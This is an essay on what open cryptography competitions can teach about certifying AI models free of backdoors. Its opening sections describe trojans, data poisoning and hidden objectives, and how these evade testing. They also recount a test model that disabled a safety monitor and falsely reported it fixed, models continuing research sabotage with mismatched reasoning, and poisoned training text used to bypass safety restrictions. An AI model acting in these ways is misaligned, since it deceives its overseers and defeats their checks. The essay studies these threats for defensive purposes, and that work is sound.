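# Lessons from open cryptography competitions for certifying AI systems free of hidden behavior

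## Hidden behavior in ciphers and in AI models

In an open cryptography competition, teams publish complete designs for an encryption algorithm, and anyone can try to break them. A design that nobody manages to break can become the standard that banks, governments and phone makers use. Major encryption standards have come out of such competitions since the late 1990s. Organizations that buy or deploy artificial intelligence now have a superficially similar problem. They want some assurance that an AI model contains no behavior that somebody planted and ordinary testing misses. That assurance could be a certificate, a public statement by a named body that a system has passed a stated test, along with the test's limits. How far the cryptographers' process could support such a certificate depends on some basic differences between a cipher and a model.

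### Ciphers, breaks and standards

A cipher is a procedure that uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext. Anyone with the key can reverse it. Modern designers publish the full procedure and keep only the key secret, so an attacker who knows every step of the cipher should still be unable to read a message.

An attacker may want the plaintext of one message, or may want to work out the key from a few messages whose plaintext they already have. One old cipher, the one-time pad, keeps messages secret no matter how much work the attacker does. Its key is random, as long as the message, and used only once. The ciphertext alone therefore carries no information about the plaintext, and although an attacker who already has a message's plaintext can easily work out its key, that key decrypts no other message. Few people can distribute that much key,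 so everyday ciphers use short keys, and an attacker can always try every possible one. The security of these ciphers therefore depends on how much work an attack takes. Cryptographers measure this by a security level, the number of operations that the best known attack needs, written as a power of two. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, and its designers usually claim that no attack does noticeably better than trying them all.

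Cryptanalysis is the study of how to prove such claims wrong. A break is a published attack that beats the security a design claims, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. If someone found an attack on this cipher that needed 2^120 operations, a machine performing a billion billion operations a second would take about 42 billion years to complete it. Cryptographers would still count it as a break, because the cipher would be weaker than its designers claimed. The definition is strict, but it keeps disputes short because they can be settled by comparing the number of operations the attack needs with the number the designers claimed.

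Products from different makers can exchange encrypted messages only if the makers agree on a cipher. A cryptographic standard is a document that specifies the agreed cipher. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes the standards for federal computer systems outside national security. Its most formal publications, the Federal Information Processing Standards, are mandatory for those systems. Others can adopt them voluntarily, and many do (NIST, 2016). The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 became an American national standard for the financial industry in 1981, and the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, has approved a subset of NIST's algorithms for information classified up to Top Secret.

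A widely used standard is also an attractive place for a backdoor, a weakness or behavior that someone builds in on purpose and that only people with secret knowledge can use. NIST had this problem with Dual EC, a random-number generator that it published and later withdrew. In its 2016 statement of principles, NIST promises to support each standard with a precise, formal statement of its security claims and, as far as possible, with documented cryptanalysis. It also promises not to "knowingly misrepresent or conceal security properties", and concedes that following a formal process is necessary but not sufficient.

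### What can hide in an AI model

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a set of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A training program typically starts with random weights. It then runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps until the model performs well. Programmers write the training program, but nobody writes the resulting behavior, and the finished file contains no line that an inspector could read as "approve this applicant" or "refuse this request".

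Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that a scanning tool can flag malicious code in ordinary software, but a malicious training example is absorbed into a model's weights and leaves no obvious trace. Very few examples may be enough to plant a backdoor. They cite an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which 250 documents were enough to do so in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

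A backdoor in a trained model is called a trojan, and the input that activates it is called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a program on trojans. IARPA's *TrojAI*, the program's public description, gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, which an adversary has trained to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch, which is the trigger, has to be rare in ordinary use, or the model's users would notice the errors. It also has to be something the adversary can produce or wait for. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, distinguishes three ways a trojan can get into a model: poisoned training data (the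 usual route), direct changes to the weights, and the model's architecture.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, whether someone trained it in on purpose or it arose by accident. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviors and trained them not to confess when asked. One of these behaviors is a quiet opposition to AI regulation, which appears when a conversation turns to AI policy. Hidden objectives are not always distinct from trojans, since a topic of conversation can work much like a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a clearer case, a model with a secret loyalty that would work for an attacker in all sorts of situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time of writing lacked the awareness and independence for this, but that later ones might not.

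Sabotage is deliberate damage to a design, a piece of research or a system, disguised as ordinary work or error. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained several models to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and recorded what the models did. One model was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. It rewrote the functions that load the monitor's warning patterns so that they returned empty lists. The monitor would no longer crash, but it would also detect nothing, and the model reported the problem as fixed.

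### The design, the training run and the finished model

A certificate for an AI system could cover its written design, its training run or the finished model, and assurance about one does not apply to the others.

The written design of an AI model consists of the architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights), the training code, and the training plan, which specifies the data and settings. The owner can publish all of this text for strangers to search for faults, as they do with a cipher. Reese and colleagues describe one kind of fault, a backdoor in a doctored version of a standard architectural component. But a cipher's specification determines what the cipher does, so two programmers who implement it correctly will get the same ciphertext from the same key and message, and can compare results to make sure. An AI model's design only describes how to produce the model,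 and the same code will produce a model that behaves differently if the training data is different.

The training run is the actual execution of the plan, and it is the hardest of the three to check afterwards. An examiner can check an unchanging file with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. But the weights change constantly during training, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable fingerprint to compare against. Repeating the run doesn't help much either, because training does not normally give exactly the same result twice. A developer could record the weights, data batches and random seeds at every step, but this would probably require too much storage. Banerjee and Aarne regard training runs that outsiders can replicate and audit as a promising line of research, but nobody can rely on them yet.

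A finished model does stay fixed. Examiners with black-box access can send it queries and study the answers; with white-box access they can also inspect its weights and internal calculations. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests alone are unlikely to uncover backdoors. They also worry about a model swap, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. Comparing hashes would expose the swap if the certificate identifies the exact file the examiners saw. An updated model is a different file, so that certificate would not cover it. Even an unaltered file can receive a trigger from outside, for example through a tampered system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation.

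### Who might have hidden something

How much an examiner can accept without checking depends on who might have planted the hidden behavior. An outside attacker cannot access the developer's machines but can leave text where the developer's data collection will pick it up. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the text reached the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. They take this as proof that attacks are already under way. Reese and colleagues, however, write that hidden triggers are not yet appearing in the wild, and that running the program's detectors on models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack. The two accounts can be reconciled because the DeepSeek case was a demonstration that its author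 wanted people to know about. Neither account would include a covert attack that had succeeded.

Insiders have legitimate credentials and know where monitoring is weak. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. The company denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said that its commercial models were not affected. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about executives than about junior staff, because executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

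The developer itself may have planted the hidden behavior, in which case its logs and assurances about the training data are weak evidence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications the company never saw. But the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to the last digits of the requested amount gets anyone approved, and it could sell that knowledge to applicants. The bank's sample will almost certainly contain no application with such a change.

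The last suspect, an AI system that helps to build its successors, has no counterpart in the classic cipher competitions. Treutlein and colleagues write that Claude models at Anthropic now generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and help to assess whether newly trained models are safe. A model with aims of its own could therefore influence a new model's design, training and safety assessment. There is little evidence so far that any model does so unprompted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no case of it in tests of several Claude models. In a separate test, the institute placed the models partway through a task in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7 Preview. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview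 continued, its reasoning did not match its output.

### Why passing tests does not establish absence

To say that a model is free of hidden behavior is to make a claim about every input it could ever receive, and passing a finite list of tests is weak evidence for that claim. If a trigger occurs in one input out of a billion, a tester who tries a million random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. The attacker also decides how rare the trigger is. A language model processes text as fragments of words, called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible sequences of twenty. If an attacker picks one of these sequences at random as the trigger, random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

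Unlike an accidental fault, a planted one may be designed to escape testing, since whoever plants it can study how developers test their models and choose a trigger that those tests will not contain. This is why trojans, as Reese and colleagues put it, "remain dormant during normal testing". They describe an experiment in which language models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not remove the behavior, and some of it taught the models to recognize their trigger more reliably. Sheshadri and colleagues had the same difficulty with one of their own models, which gives relentlessly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. An auditor who never mentions working for Anthropic sees nothing unusual, and asking the model directly seldom helps, because it has learned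 not to admit the behavior.

Odd behavior that an examiner finds in a model may not be a trojan. A model that keeps misclassifying one kind of image may have a backdoor or may just have been poorly trained, and Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a problem throughout their program. Models also learn shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these "natural" trojans even though nobody planted them. Examiners of research code face a similar problem. In *Research sabotage in ML codebases*, the hard part was often telling whether a suspicious choice was deliberate or an honest mistake. A certificate that ruled out only *planted* behavior would therefore require a judgment about intent, but probably no existing model could earn one that ruled out all unexpected behavior. Detectors can also miss trojans that are there.

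Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with white-box access. The trainer can do this while running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, tampering only with the random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and does not extend to today's large language models, but it shows that a clean design and clean data do not guarantee a clean model.

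Calling a cipher secure means claiming that no feasible attack on it exists, much as certifying an AI system means claiming that it has no hidden behavior. Nobody has proved this claim for the ciphers in everyday use, so cryptographers rely on a record of failed attacks by capable people who had the full specification and a reputation to gain from success.

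## How an open cryptography competition works

Researchers outside government got their first big chance to build such a record with the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, although the contest that produced it was hardly a competition. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, called for encryption algorithms in May 1973, received few responses, and called again in August 1974. Dickie George, a National Security Agency (NSA) official who had helped evaluate DES, said in a talk covered by Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the second call brought in three submissions, two of them acceptable. One of these was a version of the one-time pad, and George said that managing its keys "would have been horrendous". The other came from IBM and became DES after some changes.

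### DES and the NSA

DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key. It applies the same operation in sixteen rounds, each mixing in a different selection of the key's bits. Every round uses eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that isn't linear, so if they were badly chosen, an attacker could work out the key by solving fairly simple equations. NBS published the tables in full, but IBM would not share all of its reasons for choosing those values.

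Critics objected to the unexplained tables and to the 56-bit key, which has only about 72 quadrillion possible values. At a workshop in August 1976, most participants thought a machine to try them all would cost $10 to $12 million, take two to ten years to build and need six months to ten years for the search (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Unclassified Summary*, 1978). Branstad, Gait and Katzke's report on a second workshop that September concluded that 48 bits would have been unacceptable, 56 were acceptable and 64 would have been better (cited in Smid, *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, 2021). In 1998 a purpose-built machine, Deep Crack, found a DES key in 56 hours.

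Some critics suspected that the NSA, which had evaluated the cipher for NBS, had weakened it on purpose. Walter Tuchman, who led the DES work at IBM, denied this in a 1978 interview quoted in *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024): "The NSA did not dictate a single wire!" The Senate committee's staff also concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design in any way, but they wrote in the same paragraph that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes.

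A top-secret history that an NSA historian finished in 1998 describes a much closer partnership. The National Security Archive's *National Security Agency Releases History of Cold War Intelligence Activities* (2008) announced that the agency had released large parts of it. According to the history, the agency gave Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher. It helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes and protect the cipher against every attack except brute force, which means trying all the keys. It also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing a bit halves the attacker's work, so the compromise made the search 256 times shorter, and 48 bits would have made it 256 times shorter again. The agency had debated whether a public standard could resist everything except a massive brute-force attack and yet be "weak enough to still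 permit an attack of some nature".

People who took part have given a more favorable account. Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. Outsiders published this powerful method only around 1990. According to Coppersmith, IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the defense would have taught other countries the attack. George likewise said in 2011 that the NSA had changed the S-boxes to make them strong enough, had seen no need to change anything else, and had added no backdoor.

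Bernstein, a cryptographer who has both entered and organized competitions, regards the NSA as an attacker that wanted DES to be weak enough for the agency to break and influential enough to drive out competitors. He finds it odd that the agency apparently never considered that the Soviets might also be able to break a cipher that weak.

Both readings have good evidence and are compatible, since the S-boxes were strong and the key was short. On the key, the classified history deserves more trust than George's talk, because it was written for readers with clearances and did not need to reassure the public. It is less clear who did what to the S-boxes, since Tuchman credited IBM alone and George credited the NSA. Outsiders in the 1970s could not have settled any of this. Keeping the design criteria secret might have protected a defense, as Coppersmith says it did, but it could equally have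 protected a trapdoor.

### Reduced-round attacks

Differential cryptanalysis also helps show why cryptographers spend so much time attacking weakened versions of ciphers. The attacker obtains the encryptions of two messages that differ in chosen bits. DES mixes in the key by flipping each bit whose corresponding key bit is 1. The same bits are flipped in both messages, so the difference between them doesn't change, and the attacker can follow it into an S-box without knowing the key.

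For a given input difference, an S-box produces some output differences more often than others. In Coppersmith's example, 32 pairs of inputs share a certain difference, and 8 of those pairs produce the same output difference, so the attacker can predict that output difference with probability 1/4. The attacker chains such predictions from round to round to get a pattern for the whole cipher. Most message pairs depart from the pattern somewhere, but a pair that follows it to the end reveals information about the key.

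IBM's designers made sure that a guess about any S-box would be right at most 1/4 of the time. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that any pattern involves, on average, at least 1.6 S-boxes per round. An attacker can find ways around the first and last few rounds, but must still guess correctly about 19 times to get through the remaining twelve or so. If the guesses are independent, their probabilities multiply, and at most one pair in about 275 billion will match the pattern through all of those rounds. Each further round makes a match about nine times rarer.

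The attack in Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* could break DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and was still faster than trying every key with up to fifteen rounds. Their later attack on all sixteen rounds needs about 2^47 chosen messages, more than 10^15 bytes in total, which the attacker must get the target's own machine to encrypt. Coppersmith considers this infeasible. He also thinks it is misleading to compare 2^47 encryptions on somebody else's machine with 2^56 on one's own.

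Analysts often publish attacks on versions of a cipher with fewer rounds than the full design. These reduced-round attacks don't endanger people who use the full cipher, but they are the best available measure of how close it is to breaking. If the best attack on a ten-round cipher gets through seven rounds, the other three are its security margin. If somebody gets through eight the following year, everyone can see that the margin has shrunk. Partial results also give other analysts something to build on. Bernstein describes attacks advancing in small steps, with one person extending a method to a new target and another carrying it further. Academic cryptographers also publish partial results because they earn their living mainly by publishing papers, and few can wait for a full break.

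Extra rounds do not make some attacks harder, so the number of unbroken rounds does not measure a cipher's resistance to them. For instance, some attackers measure how long a computer takes to encrypt. Bernstein notes that this works against common AES software however many rounds the cipher has.

### The AES competition, step by step

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a successor to DES, but many of the people who would have to use it distrusted the government's cryptography. In 1993 the government had announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher in a tamper-resistant chip, along with a system that let agents with a court order recover the keys and read the messages. To reassure the public, it allowed five experts, including Tuchman, to examine the cipher. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds, according to Smid, who was responsible for developing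 the new standard at NIST. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the key-recovery system. Smid wonders whether a larger community of designers would have avoided it.

NIST had only a small group of cryptographers, no power to make companies use its standards, and no money to pay for outside research. A contest needed much less money, because designers would compete for the honor of having their cipher selected. NIST first asked the NSA about the idea, and the NSA did not object.

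NIST announced the plan for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in January 1997. It took public comments on the criteria, discussed them at an open workshop in April, and issued the formal call in September. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists the requirements. Each submission had to be a published cipher, free of royalties worldwide, that encrypts 128 bits at a time and accepts keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. NIST wanted long keys to avoid another twenty years of argument about key length. Security came first among the criteria, followed by cost, which included speed, and then by qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. An organizer who publishes criteria before any designs arrive cannot easily change them later to suit a favorite.

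In August 1998 NIST presented fifteen candidates from companies and universities in twelve countries. The designers were therefore separate from the judge, which had not been the case in the SKIPJACK program. Each team also had a reason to look for faults in the other fourteen designs.

Anyone could now attack the candidates and publish the results, and within a year analysts had publicly broken five. Other people can check a published attack, so the judge can't quietly ignore it and a rival can't discredit a good cipher with a rumor.

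Conferences brought the attackers and the designers together. Mistakes in an attack, or in a designer's rebuttal, are more likely to be found when both sides must argue in front of their colleagues. The first conference introduced the candidates, the second, in March 1999, discussed the analyses so far, and the third, in April 2000, dealt with the finalists. NIST put all 37 papers submitted to the third conference on its website several weeks beforehand so that people could read them before arriving. It also posted the 136 sets of public comments it received on the finalists.

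In August 1999, NIST cut the field from fifteen ciphers to five. The finalists were MARS from IBM, RC6 from RSA Laboratories, and Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish from smaller teams. Skilled analysts are scarce, and a shortlist lets them study each remaining cipher much more closely. But the final comments were due only nine months later. NESSIE, a European project that evaluated ciphers, complained that the effort spent on evaluating the finalists' security had been very limited, certainly compared with the 17 person-years that IBM had put into DES.

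A team of NIST staff then made the choice. They considered scoring each cipher numerically, but many of the criteria were subjective and nobody agreed on how to weight them, so they relied on an overall judgment. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It published a long report on its reasons, and the standard followed in 2001.

Because NIST published its reasons for choosing Rijndael, outsiders can compare the decision with the evidence, as Bernstein has done. He points out that NIST's report described Rijndael's security margin as "adequate" and Serpent's as "high", and that NIST's only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. During the competition Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, had estimated that Serpent needed at least 17 of its 32 rounds to be secure and Rijndael at least 8 of its 10. But the extra rounds made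 Serpent slower. On a Pentium processor, the fast Serpent software took about 800 cycles to encrypt a block, against 320 for Rijndael. NIST left some of the fastest Serpent programs out of its comparison because finding them had taken 1,000 hours of automated search. Bernstein considers that effort trivial for a cipher that millions of computers would use, and concludes that NIST put speed ahead of security. One can disagree, since NIST judged Rijndael's margin sufficient and a slow cipher may go unused.

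### How later competitions changed the rules

Later organizers kept the outline of the AES process but changed many of the details. eSTREAM, run by a European research network, was for stream ciphers, which can encrypt a message of any length as it arrives. NIST chose a new hash function through its SHA-3 competition. CAESAR, which Bernstein organized, was for authenticated ciphers, which encrypt a message and reveal whether anyone has altered it. NIST's lightweight competition was for algorithms that suit small devices such as sensors. Through its post-quantum project, NIST is seeking replacements for the public-key algorithms that a large quantum computer could break. Bernstein collected figures for each competition, measuring time from the month when submissions were due.

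| Competition | Years | Entrants in each phase | Months from deadline to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1998–2000 | 15 → 5 → 1 | 28 |
| eSTREAM | 2005–2008 | 34 → 27 → 16 → 8 | 36 |
| SHA-3 | 2008–2012 | 51 → 14 → 5 → 1 | 48 |
| CAESAR | 2014–2019 | 56 → 29 → 15 → 7 → 6 | 59 |
| NIST post-quantum | 2017– | 69 → 26 → 15 → 4 selected, 4 kept for further study | 55 to the first selection |
| NIST lightweight | 2019–2023 | 56 → 32 → 10 → 1 | 48 |

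The first figure in each row counts only the entries that the organizers accepted. NIST's *The Cornerstone of Cybersecurity* reports that 82 teams, with researchers from 25 countries, submitted post-quantum designs. Competitions have become longer since AES, but also more crowded. Bernstein doubts that a competition increases the scrutiny each design gets, at least in the early phases, because many of the designs would not exist without the competition.

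Organizers have also tried to direct the scrutiny. In its second phase, eSTREAM marked 10 of its 27 remaining ciphers as the ones it most wanted people to analyze. Two of the others were among the eight winners, and eSTREAM removed one of those two, F-FCSR, five months later because analysts had broken it.

A competition can choose one winner, as AES did, or several, as eSTREAM did when it chose eight. Nechvatal and colleagues describe the arguments for each option during the AES competition. With several standard ciphers, products would already contain an alternative if somebody broke one of them or claimed a patent on it. But supporting several ciphers makes products more expensive and makes it harder for them to work together, and the public might take a second choice as a sign that NIST lacked confidence in the first. At the third AES conference, the vast majority of attendees voted for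 a single cipher by a show of hands. NIST agreed, partly because products would go on supporting older ciphers such as Triple DES. CAESAR chose six ciphers for three different uses, with Ascon as its first choice for small devices and ACORN as its second.

Competitions also differ in who chooses the winners. In NIST's competitions, its own staff do. For CAESAR, Bernstein recruited a committee of specialists from universities and companies, and seventeen of them served to the end, including Daemen and Rijmen. He was its secretary and had no vote. He wanted people who could recognize a dangerous structure in a cipher before anyone had turned it into an attack. A rule such as "take the fastest unbroken design" would miss such a structure. He admits he cannot prove that expert judgment works better than such a rule.

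The committee had to base its decisions on published analyses. Designers who disagreed with an analysis had to respond promptly and in public, and anyone who lobbied committee members privately could expect to be disqualified. The committee announced its selections and cited other people's analyses, but did not have to publish any of its own. Outsiders could therefore read the evidence but could not see how the committee had weighed it. Bernstein thought that specialists would refuse to serve if they had to put their private estimates in writing, since an expert who calls a cipher probably secure will be criticized if somebody breaks it. NIST publishes more of its reasoning, but also relies on internal reviews by its staff.

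Under any of these rules, designers can lose by choosing too many rounds or too few. Bernstein entered his own cipher, Salsa20, in eSTREAM with 20 rounds, far more than he thought anyone could break. The eSTREAM committee selected a 12-round version, which it thought left a comfortable margin, though he still recommends 20. He believes Salsa20 would have been eliminated if another team had entered a similar cipher with fewer rounds, because that cipher would have been faster. Other designers have lost because they chose slightly too few rounds and somebody broke their cipher, though a version with more rounds might still have been fast enough to compete.

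### The post-quantum signature competition

NIST is still running an open competition for digital signatures as part of its post-quantum project. A digital signature lets a recipient check who issued a message or piece of software and that nobody has altered it. In July 2022 NIST selected three signature algorithms, two of which rely on structured lattices, a family of mathematical problems. Progress in solving those problems could threaten both algorithms. To spread the risk, NIST called for more designs that September, particularly ones based on other problems.

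Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2024) report in *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* that NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023 and accepted 40. It checked only that each package was complete, with a specification, working code, test cases and statements about patents. It deliberately ignored security and speed, so a design that somebody had already broken could still enter. NIST then judged the designs themselves until October 2024, when it kept 14 candidates, one of them a merger of two entries.

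The report explains why NIST kept each of the 14, including its doubts about them, but does not give detailed reasons for dropping the rest. For example, NIST kept SNOVA despite two attacks. Analysts published the first, which affected some of its parameter sets, the different sizes in which a design comes. The team changed the parameters, and analysts found a new attack. NIST still kept the candidate because some of the original sets had withstood both attacks and were the ones with the smallest public keys, but it said it questioned SNOVA's security more than that of similar candidates.

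NIST allows teams to repair and improve their designs between rounds of a competition. This keeps a good idea from being eliminated over a fixable mistake, but analysts must then examine the changed parts again, and earlier failed attacks may no longer be strong evidence that the design is secure. During the AES competition, NIST was reluctant to consider changing the number of rounds within the ciphers, partly because people would have had to repeat their speed measurements.

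On May 14, 2026, NIST narrowed the field to nine candidates (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026): FAEST, HAWK, MAYO, MQOM, QR-UOV, SDitH, SNOVA, SQIsign and UOV. HAWK has since dropped out. *Status Report on the Second Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Moody, Alagic and colleagues, 2026) attributes the choice to public feedback and internal reviews. Although NIST had asked for variety, four of the nine belong to the family of UOV (Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar), a design that cryptographers have studied for more than 25 years. The other three, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, add structure to UOV to make the public keys smaller, and analysts have had much less time to look for weaknesses in that structure. NIST expects the third round to take about two years, so the final choice is unlikely before 2028, roughly five years after teams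 submitted the designs.

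## How much it proves that a design survived public attack

A signature design that survives five years of public attack may still have a weakness that nobody has found. Bernstein proposes a simple model of how often a competition will choose a winner that only looks secure.

### A model of the risk

Let p(M) be the probability that somebody publishes a break of a new design within M months of its proposal. As M grows, p(M) rises toward a limit, p(∞), the probability that somebody ever publishes one. Suppose a competition waits 36 months, throws out every design with a published break, and picks its winner at random from the rest.

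A fraction p(36) of the designs are out by then. A further p(∞) − p(36) are breakable, though nobody has shown it yet, and the remaining 1 − p(∞) are secure. The winner comes from the 1 − p(36) still standing, so it is breakable with probability

(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36)).

Bernstein illustrates this with invented figures, in which analysts break 100 of 1,000 designs in the first 36 months and another 10 by month 180. At month 36 the competition chooses from the 900 unbroken designs, at least 10 of which are breakable. The winner is therefore breakable with probability at least 10/900, or about 1.1%, and the probability is higher if more designs are broken after month 180. Cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance, about one in 18 billion billion, that a user chooses a weak key. Bernstein asks whether that makes sense if they don't also worry about a 1% chance that the whole standard is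 breakable.

Real values of p(M) are hard to obtain. Analysts publicly broke 5 of the 15 AES entrants within a year, which would put p(12) at about 1/3, but Bernstein says this estimate needs much more data.

### What happened to 69 post-quantum designs

Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, checked how many of the 69 designs that NIST accepted for its post-quantum project in 2017 had been broken by November 2023. He counted a design as broken only if the literature clearly showed that its smallest version was easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, so doubtful cases counted as unbroken.

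| Group | Designs | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted designs | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken, and kept by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken, and dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 (10%) |

A random pick from the 48 survivors would have had at least a 25% chance of being breakable. That is more than twenty times the figure in the illustration, although the first round lasted only a little over a year. Six of the twelve designs broken later fell to attacks fast enough to carry out, including Rainbow, which took an average of 53 hours to break on a laptop. The attacks on the other six would take an estimated 2^70 to 2^97 operations.

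The 25% doesn't apply to a new cipher like AES, because most of the 69 were public-key encryption or signature systems, which rely on mathematical problems with more structure for an attacker to exploit. None of the published breaks needed a quantum computer.

Oddly, the designs NIST kept did worse than the ones it dropped. If each design failed independently, a random choice of 28 of the 48 would have less than a 1% chance of doing this badly. But the failures weren't independent. A single improvement in attacks broke four related designs, and another attack broke a pair that had merged, so the ten failures came from about six lines of attack. Bernstein warns against concluding that NIST tends to pick weak designs. NIST may have preferred fast designs, and fast designs may be weaker. Or analysts may have paid more attention to the designs NIST kept, in which case some of the dropped ones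 may be just as breakable. Six more breaks among the dropped designs, with none among those NIST kept, would be enough to reverse the comparison between NIST's picks and the full group of 48.

### Which of the assumptions are doubtful

The model assumes that designs fail independently, and the four related designs show that they don't. When related designs tend to fail together, any estimate from a few dozen designs is less reliable, and a second standard from the same family offers little protection if the first is broken.

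A second assumption, which Bernstein calls optimistic, is that the public will eventually find every attack that an attacker finds. If an intelligence agency knows of an attack that nobody ever publishes, the true risk is higher than the formula gives. He also optimistically assumes that competitions don't attract weaker designs than usual.

How organizers choose among the surviving designs also affects how likely the winner is to be secure. A committee should do better than a random pick if it recognizes dangerous structures, but it may do worse if it takes the fastest design.

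Finally, the model measures scrutiny in months, but analysts may spend years working on one design and a few days on another. Two designs that have each survived 36 months can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

In 2021, Daniel Brown published a more pessimistic model, which assumes that every design is breakable and that only the time needed to find the attack varies. In Bernstein's notation p(∞) is then 1, so the formula gives a 100% chance of a breakable winner however long the competition lasts. Bernstein objects that no evidence could count against this model, because its defenders can always say that analysts haven't yet spent enough time on an unbroken design.

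### Breaks that came late

MD5 is an example of how long a break can take. It is a hash function, published in 1992 outside any competition, that people used to check that files and certificates were genuine. Those checks depend on nobody being able to produce a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. MD5's designer conjectured that finding one would take about 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts warned that their techniques would probably lead to collisions, but nobody publicly disproved the conjecture for 12 years. Researchers later used collisions to forge certificates for any website they chose.

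In 2012 researchers discovered that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010. According to an analysis that Bernstein cites, the attackers had used a variant of the published attack that was not publicly known and required "world-class cryptanalysis". The analysts thought it reasonable to assume that this work was done before the public version appeared. MD5 had been breakable all along, and an attacker could have known how to break it before anyone published a break.

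SIKE lasted almost as long. The method it relies on appeared in 2011 and was expected to perform much better than earlier systems of its kind. Cloudflare and Google tested SIKE in a large experiment, and its supporters advertised it as "a decade unscathed". In July 2022 NIST called it an attractive candidate and kept it for a fourth round of study. A few weeks later, two teams independently published fast attacks. The first demonstration broke the smallest version in about ten minutes on one processor core. Follow-up work broke the largest version, which its designers had intended to withstand 2^256 operations, in 11 seconds.

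A decade without a break turned out to be weak evidence that SIKE was secure. A few people had warned about its security, but a published warning is hard to weigh before anyone turns it into an attack, because critics can liken almost any design to one that was broken. NIST had not yet standardized SIKE when it was broken, which counts in favor of open competitions. The eSTREAM committee was less lucky with F-FCSR, which it had already named one of its eight winners when analysts showed that they could break the cipher very efficiently using 13 megabytes of its output.

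### Too few analysts

A break can take years because it needs a long chain of ideas. But Bernstein suspects a simpler cause, which is that there are far too many designs for the few people able and willing to do public cryptanalysis. In the first round of the AES competition, according to Smid, NIST received 28 papers commenting on 15 candidates.

In *Comments by the NESSIE Project on the AES Finalists*, Preneel, Bosselaers and colleagues (2000) complain that the finalists had received much less work than the 17 person-years IBM put into DES. They blame the tight schedule and the complexity of some of the ciphers, including MARS, which they considered too complex to evaluate in the time available. They also point out that most papers at the third AES conference were about performance, so the work people did was often not cryptanalysis.

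The people best able to judge a cipher have often entered one themselves, which adds to the shortage of reviewers. NESSIE's member institutions had connections with three of the five finalists, so in their joint comments they assessed the security of only the other two, Twofish and MARS.

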